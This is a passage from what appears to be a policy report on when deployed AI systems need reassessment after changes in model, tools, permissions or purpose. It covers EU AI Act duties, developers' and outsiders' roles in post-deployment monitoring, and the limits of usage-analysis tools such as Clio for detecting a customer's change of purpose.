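The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the most explicit about access. It applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold not covered by existing safeguards. Its examples include new frontier models, agentic systems that substantially advance the capability frontier, and a "significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model", such as enabling fine-tuning, releasing the model's weights or adding significant new features. A change to an existing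 model counts only if earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Giving an existing model a powerful new tool could therefore trigger a reassessment, although OpenAI decides whether the earlier reports still apply.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) calls for a risk assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another if they have "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". New tools might count if they give the model such capabilities. Wider permission to use an existing tool is harder to fit into this wording, since allowing an agent to send emails without approval, for example, doesn't make it better at writing them.

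Anthropic used to rely on numerical triggers. The 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, or after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements in drawing out a model's capabilities. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around risk reports, which it committed to publishing every three to six months. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it explains how that model changes the analysis. New tools alone are not a separate trigger, so their effects may not be covered until the next report.

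| Framework | New or updated model | New tools on the same model | Wider permissions on the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes, if it could reach a threshold that existing safeguards do not cover | Yes, if significant enough to make earlier reports inapplicable | Possibly, as a change in deployment conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes for new frontier models; for later versions, if capabilities or performance rise materially | Only if they amount to meaningful new capabilities | Not directly |
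| Anthropic, February 2026 | Yes, if significantly more capable | Through the periodic report | Through the periodic report |

The differences matter less in Europe, because all three companies have signed the Code and so accepted its trigger for additional tools. But these frameworks mainly cover what the developer itself releases. If a customer connects a model to a payroll system, the developer may never learn of it and is unlikely to reassess the model under its framework.

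The law is not much clearer for the companies that build agents. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another firm's model, the model and the agent are regulated separately. The model's provider is responsible for the model, and the agent's provider for the whole system, including its tools. They found that by early 2026 the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents or autonomous tool use, and the European Commission describes its regulatory considerations on agents as "only preliminary".

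### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes making the company the main object of regulation, rather than the model or its use. A law would apply to the few firms that do the most advanced AI development, and could identify them by criteria such as their spending on AI research and development. Regulators would then examine how these firms manage risk across all their work, including how they secure their research and use unreleased models internally.

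Placing duties on the company works better for systems that keep changing, because the duties would continue whether or not an update has created a new model, and a regulator would not have to decide which it was. A threshold based on spending would also stay useful longer than one based on training compute if developers find cheaper ways to improve their models. A rule that applies only at release would not cover the months in which a company can use a powerful model internally before offering it to anyone.

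However, the proposal covers the technology's developers better than its later uses. The hiring assistant's vendor and the employer would both be far too small to qualify. Company-wide duties might make the model's developer more careful, but they would not require the employer to reassess the assistant before giving it access to email. A small firm could also build something dangerous on a freely downloadable model without spending enough to be covered by the law. Company-based rules could therefore replace some reassessment triggers for frontier developers, but deployers would still need their own.

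### Tiers that favour narrow systems

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, goes further in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and proposes rules that get stricter as a system has more of these properties:

- A system weak in all three would face no special requirements.
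- One strong in a single property would face requirements that depend on its risk and use.
- One strong in two would need registration, independent audits and a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level.
- One strong in all three would need official approval of a safety plan before training, and much stronger guarantees before deployment.
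- Above a fixed limit on computing power, development would be prohibited until countries agreed to raise the limit.

Aguirre wants these rules, together with stricter liability for the most dangerous combination, to steer companies towards narrow tools. A program that predicts how proteins fold can be extremely capable without being general or autonomous, so its maker would face much lighter requirements than the maker of an equally capable general agent.

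The scheme would treat the hiring assistant's new email access as a serious change if that access let the assistant act without approval, because its autonomy would rise. It would also give vendors a reason to leave out tools that a product does not need. The scheme is harder to apply to the many apparently narrow products that now run on general models. The summariser seems safe if an assessor looks only at the product, but someone could get around its restrictions. If the assessor looks at the model instead, almost every such product moves up a tier. The tiers also need agreed measures of autonomy and generality, and the thresholds for both are hard to set.

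### The same capability in different settings

The most serious objection is that a capability can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, contrast a model that writes a humorous birthday poem with one that gives mental health advice. The two may have the same architecture and largely the same training data, so a trigger based only on capability would treat them alike, even though a mistake in the second can do far more harm.

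Adding access to the test helps because what a system can reach often differs between settings. Nannini and colleagues list common kinds of agents, what they do, which systems they connect to and which laws may apply. In their account, a customer service agent that handles orders and refunds mainly raises questions of transparency and data protection, but becomes high-risk if its provider integrates it into credit or insurance decisions. A reviewer who checked the agent's connections would have a good chance of noticing that change.

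But a boundary set by capability and access misses the change when the recruiter asks for a shortlist, because the assistant has the same model, CVs and permissions as before. The vendor could have tested ranking from the start, since the model was always able to do it, but the model could also write references, estimate salaries and guess at applicants' health, and nobody can test everything. The Code and the companies' frameworks avoid this problem by concentrating on a few extreme risks. For ordinary harms such as unfair hiring, somebody has to say what the system is for before a tester can choose what to measure.

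### Changes that use no training compute

Compute thresholds have a different weakness because they miss changes made without training. For most general-purpose models, the European Commission counts only the computing power that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. Giving a model a web browser, a company database or permission to make payments therefore adds nothing to the total. Its guidelines list "expected tool use" among the facts that may bear on a model's capabilities, but only when a provider is arguing that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk group.

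Hacker and Holweg make a similar criticism of the one-third rule, which they analysed in its draft form. They add that even a little fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly, so a modification far below the threshold may still be dangerous. They would keep the threshold but combine it with "consequence scanning", a structured check for serious risks that a change might introduce. A company would become a provider if either test showed a significant change. Connecting a model to an ordinary corporate archive would normally pass the check, but connecting it to a nuclear oversight agency's documents probably would not.

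This is a sensible reply, although it gives up some of the threshold's simplicity. A company can calculate its compute, but two competent reviewers may disagree about the consequences of a new database. Hacker and Holweg also don't think that every dangerous connection should make a company responsible as a model provider. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves outdated instructions and endangers workers. Standard model evaluations might miss the error, because they would often check the answers against the same outdated documents. Hacker and Holweg would leave this case to liability law and, where they apply, the rules for high-risk systems. Someone should still reassess the assistant, but they have to assess the database and the machinery as well as the model.

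### The cost of frequent triggers

The last objection is that frequent reassessment could deter companies from improving their systems, a concern CERRE also raises about the EU's rules on substantial modification. The European Commission defends its high compute threshold partly by arguing that it lets the vast majority of developers build on existing models without excessive burdens. The concern applies even more strongly to changes in access, because a large employer may change software permissions every day.

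Not every trigger has to lead to a full assessment, though. Ordinary deployments could follow the Code in combining frequent light tests with occasional thorough ones. The hiring vendor could run its standard tests automatically whenever it changed the model, and investigate further only if the results got worse. The employer could approve a list of low-risk connections, such as reading free slots in a calendar, and require a review before the assistant could send messages or open personnel files. A change that only removed access would rarely need more than a quick check that the system still worked.

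The savings would depend on whether cheap tests can detect the changes that matter. If the tests often miss those changes, the vendor has to either pay for full assessments or accept that some dangerous changes will go undetected. The employer's list also has a weakness, because connections that are safe individually can be risky together. A reviewer therefore has to consider each new permission along with those the assistant already has.

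## The case for developers as monitors, and the case for outsiders

A trigger for reassessment helps only if somebody notices it. Some people think developers should monitor for triggers, because the records of use are on their servers. Others want governments, researchers or independent auditors to do it, because they lose nothing if a system turns out to need a new assessment. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because supporters of outside monitoring mostly want access to developers' records rather than a replacement for them. They doubt that developers will look hard enough or report everything they find.

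### What developers can do

When a recruiter asks a hosted assistant for the five strongest candidates, the request, the CVs and the answer pass through servers that the developer owns or rents. Developers already search records of these exchanges for abuse. OpenAI reported in 2024 that it had disrupted state-affiliated hackers and covert influence operations that were using its models. Anthropic reported that it had detected and blocked an attempt in September 2025 to automate cyberattacks with its Claude models. Outsiders without access to those records would probably have learned of these cases much later, if at all.

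A developer can also suspend an account, withdraw a tool or restore an earlier model within hours of finding a problem. Public authorities are slower. Under the European Union's July regulation, a national authority that suspects a breach by a company the AI Office supervises can ask the Office to step in, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

The developer also understands the system better. If the hiring assistant's summaries suddenly get worse, an outsider can see only that they are worse, while the vendor can check whether somebody changed the system prompt, the document search or the model, and can run the same CVs through the old version.

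The last argument is about privacy. A CV contains the personal details of someone who may not know that an AI system will read it, and it can leak from any organisation that receives a copy. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue for government monitoring but acknowledge this problem. They note that developers' searches for misuse are usually highly automated, so few employees need access to conversations, and accept that figures on use by sector or region could reveal gaps in the market to competitors.

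These are strong arguments for involving developers, but the published successes concern hackers and propagandists, whom a company has strong reasons to ban. An employer that drifts from using a system for summaries to using it for rankings is a paying customer doing ordinary office work. The developer may be just as able to spot this change but much less eager to look for it.

### Why outsiders want more than developers' reports

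Stein and colleagues argue that governments should take the lead, because monitoring a system after release requires several kinds of information that different companies hold. One company may develop a model, a second host it and a third build the product that people use. For example, Mistral developed a model that Microsoft hosts on its cloud service, where other companies can build applications on it. The host receives the requests sent to the model, but its customers may expect it not to read them. If a customer runs an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are public) on its own machines, the developer receives no usage records.

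Even a developer with complete records sees only its own service. Suppose many employers screen CVs with the same two or three systems. An applicant whom those systems underrate could be rejected almost everywhere, even though each employer's results look normal. Stein and colleagues give this kind of concentration as an example of what usage monitoring could detect, but a developer would need its rivals' data to detect it.

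They therefore suggest that governments request data from across the industry, such as how many requests involve CV screening and how often applications use tools, and link it to reports of harm. There are precedents in the UK, where the Office for National Statistics receives aggregated data from payment companies and a 2017 law lets it compel businesses to answer surveys. A regulator could use such totals to see whether CV screening was spreading and to decide where to inspect, but not to identify which employer had gone beyond its system's assessed use.

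Agents further limit what a single company can see. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, assess agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to track what agents do. They want monitoring to cover agents' dealings with each other and with outside tools, as well as effects that are delayed or spread thinly, and they consider how hardware and software suppliers could help. When a staffing agent rejects applicants based on a hiring assistant's summaries, the assistant's logs contain only the summaries, while the rejections are in another company's records. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) also calls for developers and regulators to prioritize visibility, partly because it helps them judge whether their rules for agents are working.

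The other argument for outsiders is that developers may have reason not to look for unassessed uses, because finding one could require them to restrict a customer, pay for tests or take on legal duties. Stein and colleagues warn that requiring companies to report misuse statistics could encourage them to detect less misuse. Citing research on drug safety, they add that industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality without the right incentives. Developers also currently choose most of what they publish. Ziosi and colleagues describe monitoring after release as largely voluntary, fragmented and weakly standardised. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some anonymised usage statistics, but disclosure across the industry is limited.

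But outsiders are not always independent. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope and could sometimes veto publication. It might help to pool funding, have a regulator assign auditors in rotation and give auditors a legal right to publish critical findings. Rigorous assessment also takes expertise and computing power that only a few organisations have, so outside monitoring could end up relying on a small group that depends on developers for access.

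Cloud platforms that host many companies' models could also act as monitors. CERRE (2025) argued that they could be pivotal for monitoring risks and sharing information, although the AI Act barely addresses them. A platform can see activity across several developers' models, which no single developer can. But it earns money from that activity, so it has some of the same reasons as developers not to look for problems.

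### Who has to watch under the AI Act

The AI Act divides the work between provider and deployer. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on how the system performs throughout its lifetime, and check that it still complies with the Act. The data may come from deployers or other sources. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. That analysis might have helped in CERRE's hospital example.

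Under Article 26, the deployer must take measures to ensure its staff follow the instructions for use. It must monitor the system on the basis of those instructions and, where relevant, pass information to the provider. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

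Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, explains that Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events that help identify a risk or a substantial modification. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control. But a provider that uses another company's model through a programming interface (API) typically cannot see that company's internal logs. It may know what its own product sent and received but be unable to find out why the model's answers changed.

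The Act originally required the Commission to set a binding template for providers' monitoring plans. The July regulation removed the Commission's power to do so, so that providers could fit their monitoring to their own organisations. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk rules apply to recruitment. Flexibility is useful because a hospital alarm and a CV ranker need different checks. But an authority may find it harder to compare vendors' plans, and a vendor could write a plan that tracks error rates closely but hardly considers what customers use the system for.

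The larger weakness is that Articles 26 and 72 cover only high-risk systems. If the CV summariser is exempt, neither its vendor nor the employer has to watch for the change that would make it high-risk. Schnurr points out that the EU's general market surveillance law also covers exempt systems, and that providers must tell the authorities if they have reason to believe a system presents a risk. But that law does not require providers to set up monitoring, and without it they may never learn of a risk they would have to report.

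### A change that nobody has to announce

Under these duties, the original provider may never learn that a third party has modified its system. CERRE finds no apparent duty on the modifier to tell the original provider, and leaves open whether the provider has to look for modifications by its customers.

The July amendments dealt with cooperation rather than notice. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that parliamentary officials provisionally agreed in March to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to make breaches punishable. The final text of Article 25 adds AI models to the inputs that need a written agreement between the supplier and the provider of a high-risk system, but it still does not require customers to announce that they have changed a system's purpose.

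In CERRE's example, a recruiting tool filters CVs through another company's general assistant, and the tool's maker is now the provider of a high-risk system. If the maker sells the tool to employers, they are the deployers.

| Provision | Who must tell or help whom | Does the assistant's provider learn of the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Article 25(1): new provider | Nobody; the new role follows from the new purpose | No |
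| Article 49: registration | The filter company registers the filter in an EU database | Only if it searches the database |
| Article 25(2): help for the new provider | The assistant's provider helps the filter company, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses | Yes, if the filter company asks for help |
| Article 25(4): written agreement | The filter company and its supplier agree on information and access | Yes, if they negotiate one |
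| Article 26: deployer's monitoring | Employers inform the filter company and, in some cases, the authorities | No |
| Article 72: provider's monitoring | The filter company collects data from employers and other sources | Only if the filter company asks it for data |

The assistant's provider never has a duty under Article 72, because its system was not high-risk before the change and it is no longer the system's provider afterwards. But the CVs pass through its servers, so it could perhaps work out what is happening from the requests.

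The assistant's provider is most likely to learn of the change in use when the filter company asks it for help. But this fails in the most important case, when the assistant's terms forbid high-risk uses. The provider then does not have to help, and the filter company would reveal a breach of contract by asking. The filter company might instead try to assess the filter without information about the assistant's known failure modes.

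A written agreement would be more reliable. Schnurr would limit this duty to suppliers that have a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and would let them rule out such uses in their terms. Otherwise, the company behind a search engine that an agent calls while running could acquire duties for a hiring system it didn't know about. But a supplier with such a contract could not rely on its terms if it had knowingly accepted the use. This is sensible, but it gives suppliers another reason not to find out what their customers are doing.

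Information also has to travel in the other direction. If the assistant's provider switches to a new model and the filter starts ranking disabled applicants lower, an employer might notice and tell the filter company, which would then have to ask its supplier what had changed. Schnurr recommends that agreements let companies request information but also require suppliers to send some of it unprompted, because a customer cannot ask about an update it does not know about. The same reasoning supports requiring customers to tell their suppliers about a new high-risk purpose. The filter company already has to register its product, so it could easily send its supplier a copy of the entry.

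Even this would work only if the filter company recognised that it had become a high-risk provider. If it wrongly decided that its filter merely prepared material for recruiters, it would conclude that the monitoring and logging duties did not apply, and employers would probably do the same. Supervision would also be split, with national authorities overseeing the filter and the AI Office generally overseeing the assistant if the same company had developed both the assistant and its model. An official who examined only the filter or only the assistant could miss the connection between them.

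### Questions that evidence could settle

Part of this dispute is about values, such as how much privacy to give up for better oversight. Much of it depends on facts that researchers could establish:

- Can developers recognise a change of purpose in their records? Researchers could supply records from customers whose real uses they had confirmed, then count the changes a developer found, the false alarms it raised and the days it took.
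- How much can outsiders discover without those records? They could list a system's uses from public sources, and an auditor with access to the records could check what they had missed.
- How much does a developer miss by seeing only its own service? Several developers could let a trusted body combine their records, which would show whether it found patterns that none of them had noticed.
- Can outsiders with ordinary customer access detect a change in capability? They could test a series of versions without knowing which ones the developer had altered.
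- Which source gives the earliest warning? For changes with a known date, researchers could compare how long it took before usage monitoring, a complaint or an incident report revealed them.
- Do developers classify their own systems accurately? Independent reviewers could classify a random sample without seeing the developers' decisions, then check whether the developers had chosen the less strictly regulated category more often.

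## Can usage records reveal a change of purpose?

Usage monitoring means analysing records of requests, outputs and tool calls to learn what people use a system for. Since late 2024, AI companies have published several methods for doing this with millions of conversations. Developers can use these methods to see how use is changing across a whole customer base, but are much less able to use them to see that one employer has started using the system to rank applicants. A developer would need to know that before calling for a reassessment.

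### What the records contain

A full record of one exchange with the hiring assistant would include the time, the customer's account, the model version, the system prompt, the recruiter's request, the attached CVs and the answer. Once the assistant has tools, the record would also include each tool call, such as a calendar search or an email, and its result.

Agents produce far more of these records than chatbots do. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of coding agents' sessions on the software-sharing site GitHub, contains 28 million tool calls, or about 46 for each session with a non-empty log. More than three-quarters of them are file operations or operating-system commands. The records of 25.3% of sessions don't identify the model. Someone working from such logs might notice that an agent's behavior had changed but be unable to tell whether its users had given it new work or its supplier had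 replaced the model.

Collecting records is easier than making sense of them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that open-source tools are most mature at capturing what agents do, and that fewer tools structure the logs. *Taxi* (2026), which presents a cheaper method of analysis, argues that having a language model read every agent run is prohibitively expensive at production volumes. Developers can read a sample instead, but a sample large enough to show a trend across all customers may reveal little about any one of them. If an employer sends a thousand requests a month, a 1% sample contains about ten of them.

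### How Clio groups conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) built Clio at Anthropic so that staff could see what people used Claude for without reading their conversations. Their paper, *Clio*, was the first published in-depth analysis of a major AI assistant's traffic.

A small language model reads each conversation in a sample and answers a set question, such as what task the user wants done, leaving out private details. For the recruiter's shortlist, the answer might be "choose the strongest applicants for a vacancy". Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm groups answers with similar embeddings. A larger model reads some of the answers in each group, writes a title and short description, and sorts the groups into broader categories. Clio discards groups with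 too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. The analyst sees the groups' titles and sizes.

The method is cheap for ordinary chats. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that running it on 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens each. An agent session with dozens of tool calls would usually cost much more to analyze than one of these chats.

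Reviewers checked 200 of Clio's summaries against the original conversations and judged 96% accurate. In a larger test, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On artificial conversations about harmful subjects, its accuracy fell to 84%, partly because some of the topics overlapped.

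These results are weaker evidence than they seem that usage records can reveal a change of purpose. The test topics included financial planning and theology, which are easy to tell apart. But summarising CVs and ranking them involve the same documents, users and much of the same vocabulary, so a system that sorts topics well could still confuse the two tasks. A vendor would have to test its monitor on labelled examples of both before relying on it.

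Anthropic uses Clio for research and for safety investigations, and only the investigations could produce an alert about a particular customer. Anthropic states on its privacy pages that Clio research covers broad patterns and never analyses a specific customer's behaviour. For safety investigations, according to Tamkin and colleagues, Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. Anthropic used this method to find a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. After giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, Anthropic also ran Clio to look for harms that its earlier tests had not anticipated.

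A developer could use the same approach to find customers who are using a system beyond its assessed use, although recruitment may be a difficult area to start with. Using Clio, Anthropic found that its existing safety classifiers often wrongly flagged requests for CV and job-application advice, possibly because CVs contain so much personal information.

### What later studies added

Other companies have since published similar analyses. Microsoft AI's *It's About Time* (2025) drew on 37.5 million Copilot conversations, using only a summary of each to identify its topic and intent. Euronews (2025) reported that a Harvard researcher and the AI company Perplexity had examined hundreds of millions of queries to learn how people used the company's browser agent. OpenAI now regularly publishes figures on ChatGPT use by region, age group and type of task. Such figures can show a trend but don't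 identify the employers behind it.

In August 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported on a pilot that let outsiders design studies with Clio, which it has renamed Anthropic Insights. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, each received aggregate results from about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford team found that people delegated consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations it studied. Researchers had thought people mostly kept such work for themselves.

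The pilot also showed how easily the method can mislead. The results depend on how a researcher words a question, and errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations. The teams first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives further warnings, and several of them matter for detecting a change of purpose:

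- Two runs on the same data produce different groups. If a group called "shortlist job applicants" grows from one month to the next, the growth may be an accident of the grouping.
- Descriptions tend to overstate harm. Clio may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", for example.
- Each conversation goes into only one group, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. A recruiter who asked for ten summaries and then a shortlist might count only as someone who summarises CVs.

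Anthropic therefore recommends using classifiers with fixed categories to measure how common something is, and open-ended groups to understand what each category contains. Using open-ended grouping, the hiring vendor might discover that recruiters had started asking the assistant to guess candidates' salaries, which nobody had thought to look for. The vendor could then add salary estimates to its list of categories and count them every month.

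### Comparing observed use with declared use

Once a classifier has sorted the requests, the vendor needs a baseline to compare them with. A declared purpose normally lists tasks without saying how often people will perform each one, and many systems lack a good list. Ziosi and colleagues note that developers are uneven in adopting the documents that record a system's intended uses and limitations. The vendor could take the expected share of each task from a supervised trial, provided the recruiters in it kept to the assessed use.

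Suppose the vendor sells a broader version of the assistant. Its assessment assumed that 80% of requests would be for summaries, 15% for drafting letters and 5% for ranking, under close supervision. A year later the shares are 55%, 15% and 30%. The population stability index, which banks have long used to check whether new loan applicants resemble earlier ones, turns the difference into a single number:

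index = sum of (observed share − declared share) × ln(observed share ÷ declared share)

Summarising contributes (0.55 − 0.80) × ln(0.55 ÷ 0.80), or about 0.09. Drafting contributes nothing because its share did not change. Ranking contributes (0.30 − 0.05) × ln(0.30 ÷ 0.05), or about 0.45. The total is about 0.54, more than twice the usual alarm level of 0.25.

That alarm level is a rule of thumb. It does not correspond to any particular probability of error or amount of harm, and it can be wrong in both directions:

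| Observed use | Summarising | Drafting | Ranking | Index | Alarm at 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large move to ranking | 55% | 15% | 30% | 0.54 | Yes |
| Smaller move to ranking | 65% | 15% | 20% | 0.24 | No |
| Move to drafting letters | 55% | 40% | 5% | 0.34 | Yes |

The index depends only on each task's share of use, not on which tasks matter. An employer could therefore quadruple its use of the riskiest function without setting off the alarm, or set it off by writing more letters.

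The alarm level is also the same however many requests there are. If a customer's habits have not changed and its requests are independent of each other, the index for three categories will average roughly 2 divided by the number of requests. For a thousand requests the average is 0.002, so even a value of 0.05 would be very unlikely to arise by chance. For twenty requests it is about 0.1, and a few unusual ones could push the index past 0.25. Real requests are less independent than this calculation assumes, because a recruiter may spend a whole week on one vacancy.

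The index works worst when the assessed use excludes a task completely, as the original CV summariser's did with ranking, because the formula then divides by a declared share of zero. Analysts usually substitute a tiny share for the zero, but the result can depend on the share they choose. For example, if the declared shares are 85% summarising, 15% drafting and no ranking, and ranking then reaches 5% at the expense of summarising, the index is about 0.20 with a substitute of 0.1% and about 0.31 with 0.01%, and only the higher value would set off the alarm.

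If the vendor already knows that ranking is a risk, it would do better to count rankings directly and set a limit on them. In a thousand requests with an expected ranking share of 5%, it should see about 50 rankings, and the number would seldom exceed 70 by chance. The smaller shift to ranking in the table would produce 200. The index is more useful as a general sign that customers are doing something different and that somebody should investigate.

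The vendor also has to make the comparison separately for each customer. If ranking rose from 5% to 30% of requests for 500 out of 100,000 equally active customers and stayed at 5% for the rest, its share of all requests would rise only to 5.125%.

### Why most alarms would be false

Checking customers one by one creates a different problem. Few of them will have changed purpose in any given period, so most alarms can be false even when the detector seems accurate. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 customers have changed purpose, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. It would correctly flag 450 customers, but it would also flag 1,990 of the 99,500 who had not changed purpose, so only 18% of its alarms would be right.

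At two hours each, checking the 2,440 alarms would take about 4,900 hours, or a year's work for nearly three full-time staff. If the detector ran every month and its errors were independent from month to month, about a fifth of the unchanged customers would be falsely flagged at least once within a year.

The 90% and 2% are assumptions. The published tests of Clio measure how well it sorts conversations by topic, so they do not show how often a detector would catch a change of purpose.

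The developer could make the alarms much more reliable by starting with customers in recruitment, credit or education, where a change of purpose is more likely to matter. If 200 of 2,000 recruitment customers had changed purpose, the same detector would flag 180 of them and 36 others, so 83% of the alarms would be right. The developer could also require a second kind of evidence, such as a system prompt that mentions scoring, before contacting a customer. But it would then miss more real changes, and targeting by sector might leave out customers who described their business vaguely.

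An alarm should therefore prompt an inquiry before any penalty. Anthropic took a similar approach with Clio in 2024 and did not act automatically against accounts solely because of the groups their conversations fell into.

### What tool calls show about agents

An agent's tool calls show more about its effects than a chat does, because they record attempts to read or change something. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published by Anthropic, analysed 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through the company's public API. It also studied Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, using samples that included about 500,000 sessions. Claude classified the records, so staff did not have to read them.

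Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the API tool calls. About 80% of all the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a human in some way. About 0.8% of the actions, or 8,000 in the sample, appeared irreversible. Humans appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, but in only 67% for highly complex ones.

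The Claude Code records show a kind of drift that happens without a software update. Newer users had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used the tool for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which suggests that many were still supervising it. But an assessment that assumed a person would approve each action no longer describes how these people work. Turns also became longer at the 99.9th percentile, growing from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, though the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

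Anthropic could follow this behaviour because it owns Claude Code and can link the requests in a session. It has no reliable way to link separate requests made through the API, which is a serious gap for products like the hiring assistant. Suppose the vendor's software sends Claude separate requests to extract qualifications from a CV, compare them with a job description, find a free slot in a calendar and write an invitation. Each request looks like harmless office work, but together they select a candidate for interview. Anthropic's classifier could use the system prompt and any conversation history sent with a request, so it might identify the purpose if the software included the earlier steps. Otherwise, it could not reconstruct the sequence.

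The figures on human involvement have a related weakness. Anthropic's checks found that Claude sometimes classified records as showing human involvement when there was none, so the estimate is an upper bound on the involvement visible in the records. But a person may later review the work of an agent that seems to act alone, and Anthropic would not see that review. API records are therefore a poor guide to whether recruiters still judge the candidates themselves.

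Anthropic also could not always tell real actions from tests. It believes that many apparent thefts of data in the sample were security evaluations, and it cannot tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place. The sample gives extra weight to agents that make many calls, and the analysis leaves out tasks that only a few customers perform. The study covers one company's models over a few months, and some of its clearest results come from a coding product. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but all of them were in Claude Code.

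### A coding tool that spread to other work

The latest comparable study from another company, *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), shows that usage records can reveal a change of purpose across a large population. It examined the use of Codex, which OpenAI originally designed for software development. Weekly active users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026, and many of the new users were not developers. OpenAI reports that the number of non-developers has grown 137-fold among individual account holders and 189-fold among organisational ones since August 2025, presumably from a small base. They used Codex for tasks such as drafting documents, analysing data and coordinating communication.

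Johnston and colleagues used fixed categories throughout. One classifier sorted requests by the outcome the user wanted, and another labelled them as software development, other work or personal use. The researchers checked the second classifier by comparing its results with the job titles of a small sample of employees. It classed over 90% of engineers as developers and over 90% of sales staff as general knowledge workers. Few usage studies test their labels against outside information, and the hiring vendor could run a similar check with customers willing to confirm how they use the assistant.

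The study's design would still miss many individual changes. It gave each person the label that appeared most often in their recent requests, so an engineer who wrote code most of the week and ranked job applicants on Friday would still be labelled a developer. Much of the analysis also used samples of 0.1% to 4% of users, which are large enough to follow a trend but would leave out most users who had changed purpose.

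Codex "skills", which are reusable instructions for a recurring task, may offer another clue. The share of active users who used at least one skill in a week rose from 5.4% at the start of March 2026 to 26.6% in June. A skill for scoring every new applicant and rejecting those below 60 points would reveal more about an employer's purpose than hundreds of separate requests. A developer could therefore prioritize changes in skills and system prompts, which are also far fewer than the requests.

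### Uses the developer cannot see

Usage records leave out some of the customers who matter most. Under a zero-retention contract, the developer agrees not to keep a customer's requests or the system's answers after processing them. Tamkin and colleagues excluded trusted organisations with such contracts even from safety investigations. Their published research left out all business customers, and the 2026 pilot left out Team, Enterprise and API customers. A large employer screening thousands of CVs is much more likely to use one of these services than a personal account.

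Open-weight models create a bigger gap because the developer receives no records from customers who run them on their own machines. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) point out that people can also modify these models without the original developer's oversight.

A customer can also divide a task between AI developers. One developer's model might turn CVs into tables of qualifications while another's scores the tables with the names removed. The first developer would see data entry and the second would see arithmetic. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio may miss misuse spread across requests to different models. An employer might split the work this way to save money, without intending to hide anything.

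Even complete records may not show what a request was for. A recruiter might ask for the strengths and weaknesses of two candidates to prepare interview questions, or to decide which of them to reject. The request and the answer could be identical in both cases. Clio analyses only conversations, so even with a better classifier it could not show what people do with the answers. To find out the purpose, somebody would have to ask the recruiter or compare the assistant's answers with the employer's hiring decisions.

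### The privacy objection

Closer monitoring means analysing more CVs and other sensitive material, often about people who have never used the system. Removing names and grouping conversations reduces the privacy risk but does not eliminate it.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested whether an attacker could extract a person's medical history from Clio's group descriptions. They used a local copy of Clio with artificial medical chats, and assumed the attacker could add conversations to the data and already knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. The attack succeeded in up to 65% of cases, and nearly all of the confident answers were correct. The automated privacy check failed to detect major leaks. The attack worked on fewer chats when the dataset was larger.

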